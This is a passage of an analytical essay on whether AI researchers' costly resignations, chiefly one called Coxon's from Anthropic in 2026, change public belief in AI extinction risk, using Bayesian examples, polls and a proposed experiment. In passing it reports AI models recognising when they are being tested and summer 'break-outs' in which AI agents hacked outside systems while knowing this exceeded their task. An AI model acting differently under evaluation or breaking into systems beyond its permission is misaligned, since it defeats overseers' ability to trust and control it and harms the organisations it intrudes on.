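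In the bottom row, researchers' beliefs are unrelated to the facts, so even perfect proof of sincerity is no evidence of danger. In the top row, the resignation adds 10 points. The gain depends on how well sincere belief tracks the truth, and the outsider learns almost nothing about that from the resignation.

The outsider's earlier opinion of the researcher also matters. Someone already 90% sure of her sincerity would go only from 17.2% to 18.1% in the middle case.

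The calculation overstates how strongly the display supports the risk claim. It treats the researcher as chosen at random, but the outsider has heard of her because she resigned. AI companies employ thousands of researchers. On these figures, 150 in every thousand would sincerely believe in the danger even if it were unreal, and a journalist could easily find one who had quit. So the outsider should expect to read about a sincere resignation whether or not the risk claim is true. The share of researchers who believe the claim would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 30% if the claim were true and 15% if it were false.

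For this reason, Coxon's and Marks's reports about what their colleagues think may be better evidence for an outsider than Coxon's own conviction. A careful survey would be better still, because it would also count the doubters. On the same figures, four researchers who sincerely reject the risk claim slightly outweigh one who sincerely accepts it.

More believers can strengthen the evidence only if they reached their views separately. Five independent believers, picked at random, would raise the outsider's probability from 10% to 78%. But colleagues at one company read the same papers and talk to each other, and people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so five of them may be little better as evidence than one.

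### Sincere people who were wrong

On 30 July 1540, Henry VIII's government executed six clergymen at Smithfield in London. Three were Protestants, and three were Catholics who had refused to accept the king as head of the Church. They could not all have been right about the Pope, however firmly each believed. Martyrs have died for so many incompatible creeds that most must have been mistaken about something important.

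People have also made sacrifices for false warnings about the end of the world. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Hardly anybody would do that without believing it, so the likelihood ratio for his sincerity must have been enormous. But his spending was not evidence that the prediction was true.

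Researchers who work on AI have expertise that Fitzpatrick lacked, which is a good reason to think that their beliefs track the truth. But experts have also acted on mistaken predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he acted on this belief by having a vasectomy after his first child. Famines did kill millions in that decade, but far fewer than he had predicted.

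Ehrlich's speciality was butterflies, and his forecast depended on what farmers, plant breeders and governments would do. The risk claim depends partly on machine learning, which Coxon knows very well, but also on how companies, armies and governments would respond to dangerous AI, which he doesn't know especially well.

Expert judgement is most reliable where experts find out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day. Nobody can get this kind of feedback on predictions of human extinction. AI researchers do get feedback on a related question, how fast AI will improve, and Lambert concedes in Interconnects that many insiders have been right about this "again and again". An outsider might reasonably trust them more because of it, but Lambert argues that a good record doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right, especially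 one of a different kind.

The forecast he has in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI until humans can't follow or control it. Coxon relies on this forecast when he accuses the companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Lambert expects AI to speed up research, but he thinks the argument overlooks the human bottlenecks in building models and deciding how to use a company's resources. This disagreement is about technology and organisations, so Coxon's unvested shares are irrelevant to it.

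### What outsiders think insiders know

Outsiders' trust in the researchers' judgement probably depends a lot on what they imagine the researchers have seen. Employees use AI models before the public does, so when one resigns in alarm, it is natural to suppose that they have seen something terrible. An outsider who supposes this should use something like the top row of the table, because a person who has seen the danger would be much more likely to believe in it than one who hasn't.

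Coxon's reasons, however, were fairly general. According to Axios, his breaking point was that AI models were becoming harder to monitor while the companies were under pressure to win. He said the models know when people are testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That is alarming, but the companies publish such findings themselves. An outsider who had imagined a hidden discovery should therefore move towards the middle row. Forlini reacts in roughly this way. She admires Coxon's sacrifice but wants screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. She also quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accuses him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

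Forlini is asking for evidence that companies have behaved carelessly. Such evidence can exist even if nobody could produce documents proving that a future system will kill everyone. If Coxon had supplied it, outsiders would have had a reason to worry that did not depend on trusting him.

Outsiders already have some evidence of this kind from the summer's break-outs. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A reader of Lambert's newsletter replied that the incident showed a substantial risk of losing control even without self-improvement. The reader cited a report which found that the agents knew the hacking was outside their task, and that their occasional ethical hesitation "very rarely limited their behavior". Outsiders can weigh that report without forming any beliefs about what researchers believe.

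Marks's remark, quoted by Newport, that senior employees are the most concerned could be evidence that concern comes from knowledge. If people worried more as they learned more, their beliefs would be fairly reliable. There are at least two other explanations. Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI when they started the company, so its most senior people were bound to be worried too. Those who have been there longest have also spent the most time among colleagues who talk about catastrophe. It would help to know whether people who joined without such fears, for instance to build products, became worried as they were promoted.

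### Fanaticism and reproach

Lambert says he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic agree that people at these companies work with "a religious energy", and that living in such an environment distorts anybody's view of technical progress. This suggests a great sacrifice could make a researcher less persuasive, because fanatics are also sincere and are more willing than most people to give things up.

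Another invented example shows how this could happen. The outsider again starts at 10%, but now thinks that one researcher in five is a zealot, who would believe the risk claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. The other researchers would believe it with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Learning that a researcher sincerely believes the claim raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 15%. Suppose also that zealots who believe the claim are ten times as likely as other believers to give up a fortune over it. If the outsider learns that this researcher has done so, the estimate falls back to about 11%, because the researcher is almost certainly a zealot, and zealots are equally likely to believe the claim whether or not it is true.

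This objection is sound in principle, but it probably doesn't apply to most of the researchers who have resigned. Ordinary people would expect someone to quit a job they thought might help kill everyone, so a person needn't be a zealot to do it. Coxon doesn't talk like one either. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly", and he criticised what sometimes felt to him like excessive paranoia at Anthropic about OpenAI and China. The objection would be stronger against a researcher who went on hunger strike, since few people would think that fearing AI required it.

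If the culture at these companies does distort people's judgement, though, resigning doesn't undo the distortion. Coxon formed his opinion while he worked there.

An outsider may also see a sacrifice as a reproach. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat-eaters what words came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% offered negative ones. The more strongly they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of meat-eaters.

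Outsiders have less reason than colleagues to feel reproached by a resignation, and another experiment supports this. Psychologists asked some participants to do a task that involved racial prejudice, then told them about someone who had refused. Those who had done the task thought less of the person who refused, but uninvolved observers admired the refusal. The members of the public most likely to resent Coxon may be those who use AI all day at work, or who have just accepted a job at an AI company. They would have a motive to decide that he was exaggerating.

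Newport tells his readers that what he has learned about Anthropic's researchers "should make you angry". He is angry because he believes they mean what they say. If someone sincerely thinks their work could kill everyone and does it anyway, proof of their sincerity makes their conduct look worse. This applies much more to Hubinger and Marks than to Coxon, who stopped doing such work.

### The distance between researchers and their audience

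People tend to learn from those who resemble them. The Solarize ambassadors were neighbours of the people they persuaded, but Coxon is a highly paid specialist with unusual colleagues. Axios says that AI researchers speak "a probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. At an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be a way of saying that nobody knows what will happen, but people outside hear it as they would a safety figure for an aeroplane. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger would either be terrified or decide that the speaker was very strange.

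This confusion may leave outsiders who take the figure literally more frightened than the researcher intended, while others may dismiss it because the speaker sounds too calm. For either group, a resignation is easier to understand than a percentage, which counts in favour of displays.

Distance matters less if someone closer passes the message on. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on elections since the 1940s that found voters were influenced mainly by talking to well-informed people in their own communities. Something similar happened with Coxon. Forlini writes that a friend who covers arts and culture asked her in a group chat what to make of "the impending AI apocalypse". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

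But the friend in the group chat would rely on Forlini's judgement, and Forlini has made no sacrifice. The display gets weaker as the message travels. Someone who hears "my friend who covers AI thinks he has a point" is no longer responding to Coxon's shares. Displays may therefore work on the public mostly by impressing a fairly small group of journalists, teachers and other trusted people, who then have to be persuaded of more than the researcher's sincerity.

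### From belief to action

Even people who accept the risk claim often do nothing about it. A spring 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that a quarter of all voters held the belief but didn't rank AI among their top two issues.

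Trippenbach and colleagues describe a similar pattern over a longer period. In various polls about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement. Searches on Google for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after hundreds of experts signed a statement on the danger in 2023. They suggest three psychological reasons:

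- People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of it become defensive and cling to the views they already hold.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage best with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

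The third reason seems the most convincing. The evidence for terror management theory is disputed, and 21 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce one of its best-known findings. Underestimating exponential growth might explain why people reject the risk claim, but not why people who accept it do nothing.

A resignation doesn't address any of these problems, because they aren't doubts about the researcher's sincerity. It might help a little by giving people a story about an individual. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Parents could imagine that happening to their own child, but it is harder to imagine being an AI researcher who gives up a fortune in 2026.

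In October 2025 they also tested messages directly, surveying 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages on AI, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall. They came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

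The test shows which messages people preferred, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. When people have to choose between messages, one theme must come last, even if all six would move them. The averages also depend heavily on wording. A single unpopular message about a chatbot acting as a therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme. The respondents chose between statements on a screen, so the test can't show whether a warning of extinction would do better if it came from somebody who had given up their shares to deliver it, though an experiment could easily check this.

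Concern about a more familiar danger doesn't guarantee action either. People in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely thought of the issue as political. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one case that seems to count against their argument. Nuclear war is also an abstract threat to everybody's life, yet the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed an attack on American cities, affected public opinion. They answer that people in 1983 remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. This may be right, but anti-nuclear campaigners also had a simple demand, to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. As many as a million people had rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982, more than a year before the film.

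Coxon's first post gave outsiders no such demand. He mainly appealed to other researchers, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Forlini had nothing to tell her friend and concluded Coxon was more likely to create anxiety than change. By November he was proposing a limit on the computing power used for training, which a voter can at least ask a politician to support.

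When a Connecticut resident bought solar panels, the purchase became a display for the next neighbour. Outsiders can't copy Coxon's resignation, so they can't persuade others in the same way unless there is something else they can do. Newport mentions that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Anyone can cancel a subscription, but doing so is weak evidence that a person fears extinction, since people also cancel to save money or because they are worried about their jobs.

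A person may also have a good reason to do nothing. One letter to a senator is very unlikely to change the future of AI, however dangerous the writer thinks AI is.

Some outsiders, though, may act without accepting what researchers say about the risk. Newport doubts that the agents these companies are building could threaten humanity's existence on their own. He still suggests it may be Congress's turn to act, because the companies are giving hacking tools to unpredictable systems while saying their technology could kill everyone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A law requiring independent safety checks could win the votes of people with either fear.

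## Whether outsiders changed their minds after the resignations

Americans were worried about AI before Coxon resigned, and the few polls that allow a direct comparison show little sign that he increased their worry. But the polls could easily miss a small effect, and so much else happened in the same weeks that nobody could attribute a large increase to him alone.

### Audience and sacrifice

Huamani reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably smaller. Even so, Coxon's audience was far larger than his predecessors'. Lichtenberg reports that Leike's post drew about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million.

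The size of a researcher's audience does not seem to have grown in proportion to what the researcher gave up. If it had, Coxon would have had to give up roughly 16 times as much as Leike and 100 times as much as Sharma, and nothing known about their shares suggests that. Kokotajlo was ready to lose about $1.7 million, but the public learned of the terms he had refused only when Vox published them a month later. Hinton gave up very little by retiring, yet people kept referring to his departure for years.

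Many people who saw Coxon's post probably never read the interviews that explained what he had given up, so for them the resignation was a much weaker display.

### What politicians said

Lichtenberg describes the political response as more immediate and bipartisan than after any earlier episode. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The following week Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, joined them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "pump the brakes" until the country has rules, including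 mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

Van Hollen's stated reason was the grave harm the technology could do, and Cruz also spoke about the danger. Neither remark depends on Coxon having given anything up. A senator persuaded by the sacrifice might not mention it, but a senator who had read about the summer's break-outs could have said the same things.

It is also hard to tell whose mind changed. Sanders was a longstanding critic of the technology companies and probably needed little persuading. Cruz's alarm was more surprising, because in 2025 he had led an attempt in the Senate to stop states from regulating AI, and the Trump administration was keen to beat China in developing it. But calling something scary doesn't commit a senator to anything. A vote for mandatory safeguards, against the wishes of his own side, would be much better evidence that he had changed his mind.

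### The same question, asked again

A poll can show a change of mind only if the pollster asked the same question earlier. Our World in Data, a research organisation that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys cover only one point in time.

The cleanest comparison comes from two Quinnipiac University polls. In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults surveyed expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the poll published on 30 September, three weeks after the resignation, 53% did, which the pollsters called little changed. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change was probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3.

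The bigger shift had come earlier. Only 44% had expected more harm in April 2025, and between then and March 2026 the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup (2026) found a similar rise in pessimism on a slightly different question. The share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level.

However, Quinnipiac's question is a poor test of the risk claim, because someone could come to believe that AI might end humanity in ten years and still expect it to be useful until then. The September poll also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The closest figure from March is the 80% who were concerned about AI in general, so the difference between the two doesn't show a change in opinion.

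The polling firm YouGov has for years asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample a month before Hinton left Google, and the firm repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2026) gives one for the spring before Coxon resigned. These polls span all the departures before Coxon's.

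| Date of survey | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned | Researchers who had left since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Hinton |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | Kokotajlo, Leike |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Sharma |

Concern fell over the two periods that include the best-known resignations. It rose in the third, but that period lasted 16 months, and Sharma's letter, which reached the smallest audience, came only a few weeks before it ended. The first figure may be a little high, because an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had been in the news in late March 2023. Even so, there is little sign in these numbers that outsiders became more afraid because a researcher left.

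Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) suggests the same. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Hinton resigned in 2023, but that was also the year most people first heard of ChatGPT. The share then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, a period in which Kokotajlo, Leike and Sharma resigned.

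YouGov's wording has its own weakness, because it mixes how likely people think extinction is with how much they mind the prospect. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully say they were very concerned, since extinction would be so terrible.

### Polls taken after Coxon's post

Some pollsters did report rising concern that September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey for The Economist on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain "following a series of warnings" that week. This is the best evidence that opinion moved, but Coxon's warning was only one of several, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed.

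Over the longer period from 2023 to 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A resignation in the final weeks of that period can't account for much of this change. It is also unclear why seeing a sincere expert give up money would persuade only liberals, unless conservatives didn't hear of it or thought less of the expert. Party politics seems a likelier cause.

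*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from September 2026. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). The difference of about 13 points may come from the wording of the questions rather than a change in opinion, because someone who puts the chance at 20% might well call it moderate but would not call it likely.

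The 53% shows that about half the public would already agree to a very strong version of the risk claim eleven months before Coxon resigned, so there were fewer people left to convert than the headlines of September 2026 implied. But the answers vary too much between polls to reflect settled opinions. In the spring 2026 poll for the magazine The Argument, only about a quarter of registered voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction. And fewer people told YouGov in April 2026 that they were concerned about extinction than had told Yahoo's pollsters it was likely. Many respondents were probably hearing the question for the first time.

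Polls vary just as much on policy, including support for something like the temporary ban that Coxon suggested. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is advanced enough to pause development outright. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from its own poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

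### How big a change to expect

The theory doesn't predict a clear jump in the polls, so the lack of one isn't strong evidence against it. Suppose, as in the previous section's invented figures, that sincere belief is twice as likely if the danger is real. Suppose also that a quarter of the public starts out only 10% sure that a worried researcher means it, and that everyone else is 90% sure. A resignation with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the doubters' confidence that the researcher means it to about 53%, and everyone else's to about 99%. The doubters' estimate of the danger then rises by about 4 points and everyone else's by less than 1, for an average rise of 1.7 points.

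That assumes everyone hears about the resignation and understands what the researcher gave up. If only one person in three did, the average would move by about half a point. Ordinary polls could not detect this change, because each poll in the comparison has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. So the flat figures show that resignations don't transform public opinion, but they give very little evidence about whether displays work on the people who notice them.

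Pollsters who interview the same people twice can detect smaller changes, because differences between samples no longer affect the comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with the same 1,241 adults in February–March and June–July 2026. Both rounds came before Coxon resigned, so they can serve as a baseline if the centre interviews the same people again. Researchers could also look for a survey that was in progress on 8 September and compare the people who answered just before with those who answered just after. Either method would measure the effect of everything that happened that week, though, not just Coxon's resignation.

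### What else happened

The summer's break-outs are the most important alternative explanation for any rise in public concern. Unlike a resignation, they are direct evidence about AI. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some testing. The news came after most of the baseline surveys, so any comparison between the spring and late September would include any effect it had. In a live conversation that The Argument published, its political data director, Lakshya Jain, recalled that polls had not shown how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make voters care about AI. If they are right, incidents should move opinion more than resignations do.

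Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres best explains Coxon's reach. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it.

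This may explain why people shared the post, but it explains less about what they believe. Between Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise. It went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

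Anger about data centres can't fully explain the post's reach either. Sharma resigned in February 2026, just as opinion was turning against them, and a few weeks later Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to a local data centre. Yet that anger did very little to spread his warning.

Unlike Sharma, Coxon had colleagues who vouched for him. Besides Hubinger and Marks, Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. By the time most of September's pollsters had finished, the public had heard much the same warning from Coxon and from several heads of AI companies. People who became worried that month may have been responding to the company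 heads rather than to Coxon's resignation.

Repetition may also have played a part. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, whose work Lichtenberg cites, use the term "availability cascade" for when a view seems more and more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can also make agreement look wider than it is, since people who privately doubt the claim may keep quiet.

A well-designed poll could help distinguish the effect of a cascade from that of a display. If repetition persuaded people, belief should be highest among those who had heard the warning most often, whether or not they knew about Coxon's shares, and it should fade as the coverage faded. If the display persuaded them, people who knew what he had given up should be more worried than people who had heard the warning equally often without knowing about the sacrifice. A pollster could check this with two extra questions,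 although people who already fear AI are also more likely to have read the interviews.

### The sceptics

Politico's pollsters found that 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt. Landymore calls these sceptics a loud minority. In theory, a resignation should influence them most, because they doubt the speaker's motives and Coxon had given up his stake in the company's success. But the question was about AI leaders, and some people who distrust Amodei may have believed Coxon from the start.

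The best-informed sceptics, such as Lambert and Newport, dispute the researchers' judgement, not their sincerity, so learning about the shares gave them no reason to change their minds. In the Politico poll, 22% of adults put the risk at very small or none. Presumably some of them agree with Lambert and others think the warnings are advertising. A credibility-enhancing display gives the first group no reason to reconsider.

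Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that trust in the speaker matters less to public concern than the theory implies. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have worried about the danger without trusting the executives who warn of it. These people might have picked up their fear from films, from news of the break-outs, or from distrust itself, since someone who thinks AI companies are reckless has more reason to fear what they build. They might also trust the researchers who leave because they distrust the people who stay, but the poll didn't measure this because it asked about leaders.

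### An experiment that could settle it

None of the experiments on priests, solar panels or climate scientists varied what an AI researcher gave up. An experiment that did could measure separately whether outsiders think the researcher is sincere and whether they think the danger is real, which the polls don't distinguish. The solar experiment in which participants overheard the ambassador's private opinion is a good model.

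All participants would read the same short warning from a fictional AI researcher, who says there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Half would also read that she resigned a week before her first shares vested, what vesting means, and how much the shares were worth. The other half would learn nothing about her job, so she would not seem to have refused a chance to act, unlike the solar ambassadors without panels.

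Each half would then divide into three groups. One would learn nothing about her private opinion, one would read a message to her sister in which she is frightened, and one would read a message in which she calls her own warning exaggerated. Two further groups would help. A group that read no warning would show how much the warning achieves by itself. A group that read that she resigned a week after her shares vested would show whether the money matters or only the resignation.

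Participants would answer two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They would first give their own estimate of the chance of extinction, so that thoughts about the researcher's honesty don't influence it, and then estimate what she really believes the chance is. Because both answers use the same scale, the experimenter could see how much of a change in people's estimate of her belief carries over to their own. If the resignation raised their estimate of her belief by 10 points and their own by 1, a tenth of the change would have carried over. It would also help to ask whether they think she is a good judge of the matter and whether they would support compulsory safety tests.

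The pattern of answers would distinguish between three accounts of how outsiders respond:

| How outsiders respond | Effect of the resignation when her private opinion is unknown | Effect when they have read the message |
|---|---|---|
| They learn what she believes and trust her judgement | Both estimates rise | Little change in either |
| They learn what she believes but don't trust her judgement | Only their estimate of her belief rises | Little change in either |
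| The sacrifice itself moves them | Their own estimate rises | Their own estimate still rises, even if she privately has doubts |

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb is 16/d² people in each group, where d is the expected difference between the two groups in standard deviations. The 16 comes from the conventions of accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

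| Expected difference (d) | People needed per group | Where a difference of this size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29 | Willingness to install solar panels, first experiment |
| 0.33 | 147 | Willingness to adopt four other practices |
| 0.25 | 256 | Support for climate policies, thrifty or wasteful scientist |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | Outsiders' own estimate of the risk, in the invented example |

The last row is based on the previous section, where the resignation raised the outsider's estimate of the danger by about 3 points. That is a tenth of a standard deviation if people's estimates have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is a guess.

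With 147 people per group, the study in the table would probably detect a moderate change in how sincere the researcher seems, but it would have only about one chance in seven of detecting a change of 0.1 in belief about the risk. A careless experimenter might then conclude that displays prove sincerity and nothing more, when the study was too small to find out.

Eight groups of 1,600 make 12,800 people, which is a lot for a psychology experiment but fewer than YouGov questioned in April 2023. Asking participants for their estimates a few weeks in advance would reduce the number, since the experimenter could then adjust for each person's starting point. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers four months apart about AI's effect on the country. If estimates of extinction were equally stable, about 950 people per group would be enough. Testing whether the effect shrinks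 once people know her private opinion takes roughly twice as many, because it compares one difference with another.

The early questionnaire could also identify the people who regard warnings about AI as marketing. If they make up 26% of the sample, as in the Politico poll, a group of 1,600 would include about 416 of them, enough to detect a difference of 0.2. Henrich's theory predicts that the resignation would change their views more than anyone else's.
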